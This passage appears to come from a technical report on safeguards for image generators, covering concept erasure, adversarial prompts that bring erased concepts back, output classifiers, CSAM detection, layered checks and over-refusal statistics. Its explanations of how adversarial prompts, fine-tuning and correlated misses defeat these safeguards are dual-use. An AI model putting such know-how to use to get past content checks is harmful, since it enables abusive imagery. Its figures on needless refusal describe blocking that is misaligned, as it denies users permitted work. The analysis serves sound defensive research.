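Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and changes the guidance formula. Besides the estimates for the prompt and the empty prompt, the network makes one for a text *s* that describes unwanted content. Schramowski and colleagues used a list of 20 terms, among them violence, nudity and theft. The estimate that the system uses becomes

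ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) + w · ( ε̂(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) − γ )

γ = μ · ( ε̂(zₜ, s, t) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) )

Subtracting γ moves the picture away from the unwanted content. The factor μ protects the rest of the picture, because the software calculates it separately for each number in the grid. If *d* is the prompt's estimate minus the unsafe text's estimate, then

μ = min(1, |a·d|) where d < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

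The scale *a* is between 100 and 3,000 in the recommended settings, and the threshold λ is between 0 and 0.03. (The paper prints "max" in place of "min", but its description of a factor clipped at 1 fits "min".)

If the estimates are 0.20 for the empty prompt, 0.30 for the prompt and 0.32 for the unsafe text, *d* is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02. This is below a threshold of 0.01, and with *a* = 1,000 the factor μ is 1. So γ is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12, and guidance at 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05. Without γ, the result would be 0.95. If the unsafe text's estimate were 0.10, *d* would be 0.20, μ would be 0, and the result would stay at 0.95. An ordinary negative prompt has no such threshold, so it affects the whole grid.

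SLD also has a warm-up period, during which γ has no effect, so that the picture's layout can form undisturbed. A long warm-up limits the changes to fine details, which is good for harmless prompts, but γ probably takes effect too late if the layout itself is the problem. A momentum term strengthens the push on numbers that SLD keeps moving in the same direction.

The operator can change the list of unwanted content by editing a sentence. SLD needs three network estimates in every round, while ordinary guidance needs two. It also relies on what the model has learned about the unwanted content, so it works only if the model can still detect that content.

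### Why an erased concept can come back

ESD-x and UCE change how the generator responds to text. They leave most of the weights that turn a rough shape into a detailed picture unchanged, including whatever those weights learned about drawing the erased concept. The erased word no longer makes the model draw the concept, but another embedding might. UCE's first sum covers only the embeddings on the developer's list. If "bicycle" is on the list and "two-wheeler" is not, the edit affects "two-wheeler" only to the extent that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

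*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents CASE, a method intended to narrow this gap. CASE also solves for new weights with a formula, but it works from the cross-attention layers' output during denoising. That output reflects how the generator uses a text, so it may capture variations of a concept that a short list of phrases misses. *EMMA* (2026), a benchmark for concept erasure, includes indirect prompts for the same reason.

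*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) claims in its abstract that a user cannot circumvent its method, ESD, even with access to the weights. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested erased models with adversarial prompts, and the results of its benchmark, UnlearnDiffAtk, contradict that claim. The ESD model still drew the erased concept in 14% of cases with unaltered prompts and in 60% with adversarial ones. For Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method, the rate rose from 52% to 96%. Erasing a concept thus made it harder to generate, but much less so for someone deliberately trying to generate it. ESD erased more than Forget-Me-Not but also did more damage to image quality, raising the FID from 16.7 to about 21, while Forget-Me-Not left quality practically unchanged.

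### Training against adversarial prompts

The natural reply is to include adversarial prompts in the training. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) does this with AdvUnlearn, which builds on ESD. Training alternates between finding a prompt that brings the concept back in the current model and adjusting the model so that this prompt no longer works. In outline, the loss is

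L = L_ESD(c′) + β · E ‖ ε̂_θ(zₜ, u, t) − ε̂₀(zₜ, u, t) ‖²

Here L_ESD(c′) removes the concept, using ESD's loss with the adversarial embedding c′ in place of the plain one. The other term, weighted by β, penalises the model for departing from the original model's estimates on ordinary prompts *u* from a separate set. The researchers added it because adversarial training alone significantly reduced image quality.

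Retraining the text encoder also gave more robust results than retraining the denoising network, with a better balance between erasure and quality. This is a little surprising, since the denoising network keeps its full ability to draw the concept. But every prompt has to pass through the encoder, so removing routes to the concept there blocks many of the prompts that would otherwise produce it. An encoder trained for one model can also work in others, but only if they use CLIP too, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

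RACE and Receler also train against adversarial prompts. Receler puts the changes in small added modules and is designed to confine them to the parts of the image where the unwanted concept would appear.

### Thirteen methods compared

Chen and colleagues applied thirteen removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted pictures with nudity, violence or horror. Human annotators found such content in 42% of 8,015 pictures from the original model. The offensiveness of a prompt was a poor predictor of whether its picture would be unsafe. One collection of prompts consisted entirely of highly toxic sentences from the forum 4chan, yet only 23% of its pictures were unsafe, partly because many of the sentences described nothing that a model could draw.

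The table shows how much each method reduced the number of unsafe pictures, as judged by a model that answers questions about images. The adversarial test used 501 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. SalUn finds the weights that respond most to unsafe pictures and retrains them.

| Method | Reduction on the four prompt collections | Reduction on adversarial prompts | Training time for one concept |
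|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum strength | 91.8% | 96.1% | none |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 34.3% | none |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 10 hours |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 55.9% | 8 minutes |
| SLD, medium strength | 58.4% | 32.0% | none |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 1 minute |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | 2 minutes |
| ESD-x | 7.9% | 14.6% | 7 minutes |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 7 minutes |

ESD's scores on the prompt collections look very poor, but they come from using it to erase 14 terms from all three themes at once. When Chen and colleagues used ESD-u against nudity alone, it removed 64% to 72% of the nude pictures that the I2P prompts produced. It did far worse on violence and horror, so the method seems to suit a single concrete target. The adversarial test used models trained for one theme at a time, which is why some methods appear to do better there than on the collections. It is therefore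 safer to use the two columns to compare methods with each other than to measure how much an attack weakens any one of them.

Horror was the hardest theme for the fine-tuning methods to remove. Nudity and violence usually involve something specific, such as a body part or a weapon, whereas mood alone can make a picture frightening.

Stronger erasure usually lowered image quality. SLD's FID on 10,000 ordinary captions rose from 24.0 at medium strength to 33.4 at maximum strength. ESD-u had the best FID, 17.8, but removed the least. MACE had by far the worst, 51.2, and its pictures matched their captions poorly. This may explain some of its resistance to adversarial prompts, because a model that produces poor images also produces fewer recognisable violations. SalUn suppressed harmless body parts such as feet and bellies even more than sexual ones, apparently because its training on unsafe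 pictures had linked the whole human body with nudity.

On these figures, SLD at maximum strength is the best choice for an operator who keeps the model on its own servers and can accept the loss of quality. AdvUnlearn is the strongest of the methods that change the weights, but it needs ten hours of training per concept, so training takes a long time if the rules cover many subjects.

### Does erasure survive harmless fine-tuning?

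Developers often fine-tune a model after its release, for instance on a customer's product photos or a cartoon style. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested whether this undoes safety training even when the new pictures contain nothing harmful. They measure robustness as

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)), where Δ = harmfulness after fine-tuning − harmfulness before

If nothing changes, Δ is 0 and R is 0.5. R rises above 0.5 if the model has become less harmful and falls below it if the model has become more harmful. The harmfulness scores come from two image classifiers, whose combined results agreed well with the judgments of three human annotators on 250 pictures.

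In their main test of whether removal survives a routine update, Alam and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 5,000 captioned everyday photos. Higher scores mean the removal survived better. RECE, a refinement of UCE, scored 0.980, UCE scored 0.942, and ESD scored 0.684. AdvUnlearn, which had held up best against adversarial prompts among the methods that change the model's weights, scored 0.159, the second-lowest of eleven methods and just above Forget-Me-Not.

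The size of the effect is unclear. The paper's safety formula measures harmfulness from 0 to 100, and on that scale AdvUnlearn's score would correspond to a rise of under two points. But SalUn's published scores would then imply negative harmfulness after fine-tuning, so the scales can't be the same throughout. Alam and colleagues advise reading the benchmark's overall score as a ranking, and that is also the safest way to use these numbers.

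Captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi lowered scores more than English ones did, bringing ESD's average down to 0.291 and UCE's to 0.571. The pattern also held on newer models. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, ESD scored 0.682 and UCE 0.910 after fine-tuning on everyday photos. When Alam and colleagues tried adversarial prompts on the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 models, scores fell further, to 0.020 for ESD and 0.384 for UCE.

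Their explanation is that UCE and similar methods spread the safety change across many layers, while AdvUnlearn relies on something narrower. This explanation doesn't fit UCE very well, since UCE edits only the key and value matrices. Alternatively, AdvUnlearn may depend on how the denoising network responds to the retrained encoder's embeddings, and fine-tuning the network may change that response. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation.

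An operator may not notice the loss, because fine-tuning improved AdvUnlearn's image quality and how well its pictures matched their prompts, so the update would look successful on the usual measures. Reapplying the erasure method after fine-tuning restored 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not. Repeating both the erasure and the safety tests after every update would be sensible.

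### Models with public weights

People who run a downloaded model can leave out any safeguard that is a separate program. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues note that users can easily disable Stable Diffusion's image filter, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that generated pictures the filter would have blocked. Users can also leave out SLD, because it is part of the sampling software. Chen and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for open models, including the one that scored highest in their comparison.

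Editing a model's weights makes misuse harder for people who use the model unmodified, but it offers less protection against determined users. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on pictures of the erased concept, and if the developer ever released an unedited version, copies will still be around. Some researchers have tried to make weights resist this kind of retraining. The 2025 survey of concept erasure describes one method, IMMA, which alters a model in advance so that later fine-tuning for unauthorised purposes works less well. For now, the best time to remove content from an open model is before its first release.

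Many developers of open models appear not to have removed unwanted content from them. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and lets people use them through web applications. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, seven of the nine complied with a plain request to remove clothing from a picture of a person. The researchers used no adversarial wording, so the audit shows that those seven models lacked an effective safeguard against such requests, but it doesn't measure how well safeguards resist attack.

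AI Forensics also set up Spaces that recorded requests without producing any pictures. In seven days they received more than 1,000 prompts with uploaded images. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones asked to undress someone. Nearly 7% of the requests to undress someone involved children, or roughly 40 in every 1,000 requests overall. The figures show what people ask of an unrestricted editing tool, though those who look for one are not typical users.

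Hugging Face's policies prohibit non-consensual sexual imagery. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, said that the platform leaves safeguards to individual developers, many of whom have added none. He said Hugging Face could filter both prompts and images itself. This would help on Spaces, where models run on a hosted service and users can't switch the filter off, but not with models that people download and run on their own computers.

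## Checking the image after generation

The image check, D in the failure condition, evaluates the generated image, so it can catch a forbidden detail that nobody requested or one that got past both the prompt check and an in-model safeguard. But a check that uses only the pixels has no information about what the user asked for.

### Comparing a picture with stored concepts

The developers of Stable Diffusion released it with an image filter that uses CLIP to compare each picture with concepts whose embeddings they calculated in advance. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, count 20 such concepts, including "nude" and "porn". If *v* is the picture's embedding and cₖ is the stored embedding of concept *k*, the filter replaces the picture with a black one when

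cos(v, cₖ) > γₖ for at least one *k*

where γₖ is the concept's threshold. Three of the 20 concepts relate to children and never block a picture by themselves. If a picture matches one of them, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. That is a bigger change than it looks, because even a picture and a text that belong together usually have a similarity of only about 0.3 in CLIP.

Suppose an operator forbids images of bicycles and sets that threshold at 0.22. A close-up of a bicycle might score 0.27, and the filter would block it. A street scene with a bicycle chained to a distant railing might score 0.19 and pass, because one embedding summarises the whole picture and the bicycle contributes little to it.

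The filter also checks only for the stored concepts, which probably explains why it flagged so few of the violent pictures in the *ART* tests. The documentation gives operators little help. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives the purpose as identifying NSFW ("not safe for work") images, but has only "More information needed" under developer, licence and model description.

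### Q16 and NudeNet

Developers can also train a classifier on labelled pictures instead of choosing concepts by name. Q16 keeps CLIP fixed and learns two text embeddings, s₊ for morally positive pictures and s₋ for negative ones. Neither has to correspond to any actual words. The probability that a picture is negative is

Pr(negative | v) = exp(cos(v, s₋)/τ) / ( exp(cos(v, s₋)/τ) + exp(cos(v, s₊)/τ) )

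where τ sharpens the contrast, as it does in CLIP's own training. With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.25 to s₋ and 0.23 to s₊ give a probability of 88%, so a small difference in similarity can produce a confident answer.

Q16 is named after question 16 in a questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about offensive, insulting or threatening content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) presents Q16 as a way to reduce the manual work of finding such images in large collections. A reviewer doing that work can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but when Q16 checks generated images, a false alarm withholds the image from the user. Q16 also gives a single answer for every kind of harm, so an operator can't set it to allow war scenes but block gore.

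NudeNet is an image-recognition network that its developers trained from scratch on labelled real-world pictures, without using CLIP. It detects only nudity, so it doesn't flag a picture of a stabbing if everyone in it is clothed. The table shows how these and the other conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* work.

| Classifier | Network | Method | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | CLIP | comparison with stored concepts | none beyond CLIP's own |
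| Q16 | CLIP | two learned text embeddings | real |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | simple layers on top of fixed CLIP embeddings | generated |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP | a simple layer on top of fixed CLIP embeddings | real |
| NudeNet | Xception | training of the whole network | real |

### Vision-language models with written rules

An operator can give a vision-language model a picture and a set of written rules, and ask whether the picture breaks them. Qu and colleagues tried three instructions. In the first, they asked only whether the picture was safe. In the second, they added definitions of the forbidden content, and in the third they also told the model to set aside its own idea of what is unsafe. The models often answered in long sentences, so the researchers trained a small language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

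The written rules for a vision-language model are as easy to change here as in a prompt check, but the model is slower and more expensive than a small classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the same trade-off for text. Its model reasons from a written policy, yet OpenAI advises that a dedicated classifier may do better on complex risks. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning model should assess. If a fast classifier forwards 5% of a million images, the slower model has to examine only 50,000. The slower model can't catch violations that the fast classifier doesn't forward, so the fast classifier needs a low threshold for forwarding images.

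### UnsafeBench: how well the checks work

Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of harm from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They used 158 related keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results and discarded the pictures they could not classify, which left 10,146. About half of these were generated, and 4,048 were unsafe.

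The labels are themselves uncertain. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.47, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes will therefore be on pictures that divided the researchers too.

Qu and colleagues scored the five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models (GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP) by F1:

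F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, and recall is the true positive rate. The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. If precision and recall are both 0.6, the check misses 40% of unsafe pictures, and 40% of the pictures it flags are safe. The vision-language models recognised a wider range of harm than the conventional classifiers. GPT-4V did best overall but still missed some hateful symbols, such as neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

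Even a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because about 40% of the test pictures are unsafe. A classifier with 80% precision and recall on the whole set would wrongly flag 13% of the safe pictures. With the same error rates on a service where 1% of pictures break the rules, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

### Why generated pictures are harder to classify

The conventional classifiers trained only on real pictures, such as NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, did worse on generated ones. The cause is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the pictures a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. When Qu and colleagues compared CLIP-style summaries of real and generated pictures, the two formed separate clusters. The generated pictures were also noisier and more complex on average.

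Style and layout both made unsafe content harder to detect. Many generated pictures showed it in an artistic style. If a classifier has learned to recognise nudity from the texture of skin in photographs, a watercolour nude has little of the texture it relies on. Other pictures combined several scenes in a grid, where a single unsafe panel may take up only a quarter of the picture.

Most of the classifiers were also easier to mislead with small, deliberate pixel changes on generated pictures than on real ones. This matters less for the final check in a hosted product, because a user can't alter the picture between generation and inspection. It matters more for uploaded pictures, which OpenAI also checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

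To reduce the shift, Qu and colleagues trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on both kinds of picture. It is a version of LLaVA that they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + B·A

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have only 65,536 if the narrow side is 8. This makes fine-tuning practical with a few thousand labelled pictures.

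PerspectiveVision had the best results of the classifiers tested on five outside datasets, and it resisted pixel changes better on both real and generated pictures. Qu and colleagues credit the generated pictures in its training data. Those pictures probably helped, but PerspectiveVision also differs from NudeNet in starting from a vision-language model and learning all 11 categories. The benefit may not last, because Lexica's pictures came from models like early Stable Diffusion, and current generators produce much more convincing photographs. An operator would have to keep adding pictures from new models.

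### T2ISafety and its trained evaluator

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the CVPR conference, has a larger dataset and finer categories, with 68,000 labelled images and 44 categories grouped under toxicity, privacy and fairness. Privacy includes public figures, identity documents and intellectual property, which a nudity or violence classifier would not detect. Two of ten annotators independently labelled each image, and when they disagreed, another annotator added a label and the majority decided.

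Li and colleagues used these pictures to train ImageGuard, an evaluator that starts from the vision-language model InternLM-XComposer2. Its instructions contain the definition of each category. The researchers also added cross-attention to some of its layers, so that the text of the rules could draw on the relevant parts of the picture. In outline, the new text representation is

T′ = T + g · Attention(T, V, V)

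where the text tokens T supply the queries and the picture's tokens V supply the keys and values. The factor *g* starts at zero, so the added layers have no effect at first and training brings them in gradually. The loss combines the model's usual text prediction with a contrastive term like CLIP's, to which the researchers gave a weight of only 0.01.

Li and colleagues report that ImageGuard detects risks that even very large proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, fail to identify correctly. This is good evidence that a small specialised model can beat a large general one at applying a particular set of rules, but weaker evidence that the large models couldn't recognise what was in the pictures. ImageGuard had learned from thousands of decisions by the same annotators, including decisions on borderline cases, while a general model had to infer how they would decide from the definitions.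 The proprietary models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Fairness is different because no check of a single picture can judge it. Suppose a generator draws 100 doctors and 90 are men. Each picture is unobjectionable, and only the whole set shows the imbalance. Li and colleagues measure it with a normalised Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = (log n − H(P)) / log n, where H(P) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x)

Here *n* is the number of groups and P(x) is the share of pictures that show group *x*. The score is 0 if all groups appear equally often and 1 if only one appears. For the doctors, it is 0.53. An equal split is only one possible target, and not every request calls for it.

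### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs a separate check because possessing it is a crime in most countries, so few developers can lawfully train on it. OpenAI's general moderation model accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to that model.

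Platforms have traditionally relied on hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching can't identify a newly generated picture, because nobody has recorded its fingerprint. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for detecting previously unknown material are commercially available.

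In November 2026 OpenAI released another classifier, free to vetted organisations, and documented it in the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI (2026)). It estimates how likely a new picture is to be CSAM. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes its output as risk scores that help reviewers decide which pictures to examine first. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

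Detection rates differ sharply by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. They call on OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. Developers of rival classifiers publish no such cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their products do better.

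ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, was a launch partner for the classifier, and Camille François, a reviewer who praised the card alongside Rodriguez, works there. Their praise for OpenAI's openness is therefore not entirely independent. This hardly affects the error rates, which come from OpenAI and are unflattering.

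In an evaluation on images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

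Three companies tried the classifier before its release. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but the ban rate is a weak measure of accuracy because a company may have other reasons not to ban someone.

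None of these figures is a false positive rate, but fal's result suggests how low it has to be. If one picture in 10,000 were abusive and the classifier caught 80% of abusive pictures, a precision of 72% would require a false positive rate of about 0.003%. ROOST also warns that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Organisations that want access must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC.

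### What the pixels do not reveal

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the picture, and consent is the clearest case. A nude picture of a model who agreed to it can be as realistic as one generated from a holiday photo that a woman's former partner uploaded, and an image check could give both the same score. More training pictures would not help, because the difference is whether the woman in the picture consented.

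Checking an image can only partly establish whom it depicts. A classifier can learn the faces of public figures from labelled photographs, but it has no such photographs of most private individuals. It also can't distinguish an image of a real person from one that resembles them by chance. An operator could compare faces with a database, but it would have to collect the faces of the people it wants to protect.

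Age is hard to check because an invented person has no date of birth. The check can only estimate how old the person looks, and people disagree about faces in the late teens. A strict threshold blocks some pictures of young-looking adults, while a looser one lets through some that most people would take to show a minor. The strict threshold is better for sexual content because blocking a legitimate picture does far less harm than allowing one that appears to show a minor.

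Intent often decides whether a picture is acceptable. A close-up of a deep wound may be meant to train nurses or to frighten a classmate. Someone might use a realistic picture of a flooded city to illustrate a novel or post it as false news of a flood. *UnsafeBench* includes deception as a category, but whether the flood picture deceives anyone depends on its caption and on whether the city really flooded.

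An image checker has to recognise a symbol, which GPT-4V failed to do for some tattoos, and then work out what it means in that setting. A swastika may belong to a Hindu temple, a history museum or a neo-Nazi banner, and a picture of the symbol alone doesn't show which. The policy behind *UnsafeBench* also counts comparing certain groups to animals as hate. A picture of a monkey is harmless by itself, but it becomes an insult if the user asked for a portrait of a named ethnic group.

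## Why both the prompt and the image must be checked

The prompt alone isn't enough to predict everything the generator will draw, and some facts needed to judge an image aren't in its pixels. An operator can check both, but the second check adds little if it misses the same requests as the first.

### Multiplying the chances

For a forbidden request, the chance that all three parts of the failure condition hold is

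Pr(success) = Pr(C = 1) · Pr(y ∈ F | C = 1) · Pr(D = 1 | C = 1, y ∈ F)

A forbidden request succeeds only if the prompt check passes it, the generator draws the forbidden content, and the image check passes the picture. The chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If the prompt check misses 10% of forbidden requests, the generator draws the forbidden content half the time, and the image check misses 10% of those pictures, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5% of forbidden requests succeed. With only one of the two checks, 5% would succeed.

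The third factor, the image check's miss rate, is easy to get wrong because it concerns only pictures whose prompts have already passed the prompt check. An operator who tests the image check on a general collection of forbidden pictures measures a different rate. Suppose the image check misses 10% of that collection but 60% of the pictures whose prompts passed the prompt check. The success rate is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%, not the 0.5% that the operator would calculate from the general collection. Someone who keeps trying new requests would need about 23 attempts for an even chance of success, rather than 139.

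In-model safeguards and language models that rewrite requests both lower the second factor. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* finds that Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to modify the prompt to make the picture milder. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relies more on blocking, and when a request gets past its filters, the picture tends to be highly toxic or disturbing. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both rates are low, but the contrast shows why an operator should care what the generator does after a filter fails.

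### Why the checks miss the same requests

Two checks can make related mistakes even if they share no components, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 100 out of 600 forbidden requests are hard. Each check misses 60% of the hard requests and none of the easy ones, so it misses 10% overall. The prompt check lets 60 requests through. The generator draws something forbidden for 30 of those, and the image check misses 18, or 3% of the original 600.

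A prompt check and an image check are more likely to miss the same content if they share an encoder. Latent Guard, which checks prompts, often relies on CLIP, as do Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter, which check images. If an extremist group's symbol rarely appeared in CLIP's training data with a caption that explained it, CLIP may not associate either the symbol's name or its picture with hate. Prompt and image checks built on CLIP would then both miss it.

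Shared training data can have the same effect. An operator usually has people label both prompts and images using one list of forbidden categories, so a harm missing from the list is absent from both training sets. OpenAI's moderation service goes further and uses a single model for text and images, whose output includes the type of input that triggered each category. OpenAI continuously collects and labels training data for this model, guided by production use. This keeps the data current, but if new examples come mostly from violations that someone noticed, those that every check missed will be under-represented.

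Attackers drop requests that fail and keep those that work, so a check faces a much higher share of hard requests from them than it does in a random sample. In the example, an attacker who sent only hard requests would succeed 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18% of the time. A prompt check also normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, so once a prompt has passed, only the generator and the image check can stop repeat attempts. The operator can respond by checking a user's history as well as each request. OpenAI does this for biological misuse of ChatGPT Images 2.0 and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern.

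### How OpenAI combines its checks

OpenAI has described a layered design in several system cards. The 2025 version, 4o image generation, was part of the GPT-4o chat model and was autoregressive, meaning that it produced a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists three points at which the system could stop a request:

- The chat model could refuse to start the image tool.
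- After the chat model had called the tool, text and image classifiers could block the prompt.
- After generation, CSAM classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies could block the picture.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a similar structure. Safety classifiers first decide whether the request may go to the image model. Before generation begins, a safety reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, also examines all the text and images that the image tool receives. It later examines the finished picture.

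OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes safeguards that keep these foundations but put more emphasis on interpreting the request. Language models now carry out the first policy check. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about a prompt's intent as well as OpenAI's policies, and the system analyses uploaded images together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. This joint analysis matters most for the argument here because it can reveal harm that exists only in the combination of prompt and image.

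The card for version 2.0 also reports a test of how far the two checks overlap. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, had a judge pick out the violations, and recorded whether each check would have caught them. The table gives the misses, calculated from the published catches. The last row shows how many images both checks would have missed if their errors were independent. For the standard mode, this is 156 × 87 / 685.

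| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations, according to the judge | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check missed | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Image check missed | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Both would miss if errors were unrelated | about 20 | about 56 |

The overlap is surprisingly small. In standard mode, the image check missed 17% of the violations the prompt check had missed and 11% of those it had caught. In thinking mode, the figures were 24% and 22%. Chance could account for much of the seven-image excess in standard mode. On this evidence, OpenAI's two checks are much closer to the 0.5% example than to the 3% one.

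The overlap in what the two checks miss is probably larger in practice, for two reasons. First, an automated grader identified the violations, making ten judgments per image, so a violating image that the grader and both checks missed would not be counted. Second, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, whereas an attacker who adapted to both checks would concentrate on the cases that both miss.

The factors in the product affect one another, as the thinking mode's results show. This mode produced violations less than a third as often as the standard mode, but both checks missed a higher share of them, probably because it had already turned the easier requests into safe ones. Undetected violations made up 0.84% of its images, compared with 0.87% in standard mode. Multiplying the thinking mode's violation rate of 6.7% by the standard mode's combined miss rate of 3.9% would have given only 0.26%.

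### The price of another check

Every check that can block a request also adds false alarms. If the checks wrongly block shares f₁ and f₂ of the allowed requests, and their errors are unrelated, the combined over-refusal is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If a system blocks any request that either the prompt check or the image check flags, and each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, the system wrongly blocks 9.75% of them when the two checks' errors are independent. If both checks wrongly flag the same requests, the total is only 5%. An operator therefore wants the checks to miss different violations but wrongly flag the same harmless requests, and there is no obvious way to get both.

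OpenAI measured this trade-off for 4o image generation with an automated test built from thousands of conversations by external red-teamers. With prompt and output blocking, the rate of unsafe output was 4.5% and the rate of over-refusal was 5.9%. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose to 14.4%.

OpenAI repeated the test with synthetic conversations and with text prompts based on real-world scenarios.

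| Test set | Chat refusals | Avoiding unsafe output | Avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| External red-teamers | off | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| External red-teamers | on | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | off | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | on | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | off | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-world scenarios | on | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the synthetic conversations, chat refusals raised over-refusal by 6.9 points and safety by only 0.6 points, a poor trade-off for most kinds of content. The real-world scenarios look better, since both scores changed by only 0.3 points, but allowed requests far outnumber forbidden ones. On the earlier service with a million prompts, of which 1% violate the rules, a change of 0.3 points in each rate would stop about 30 more violations and refuse about 3,000 more legitimate requests. That would be worthwhile if the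 violations were sexual images of children, but probably not if they were cartoons with too much blood.

The increase in over-refusal also varied by subject. For erotic content in the red-teamers' conversations, chat refusals raised over-refusal only from 8.8% to 11.6%, but they improved safety by just 0.8 points. An operator could therefore let the chat model refuse freely on some subjects and leave others to the later checks.

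OpenAI was trying to refuse fewer requests at the time. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by the company's head of model behaviour, describes a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach focused on real-world harm. For example, OpenAI tried to block all pictures of public figures in the DALL-E series. With 4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but still tried to block violent, hateful or erotic ones. A name in the prompt was no longer enough to decide whether to refuse, so more depended on what the picture showed the person doing.

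### Harmless words in a harmless picture

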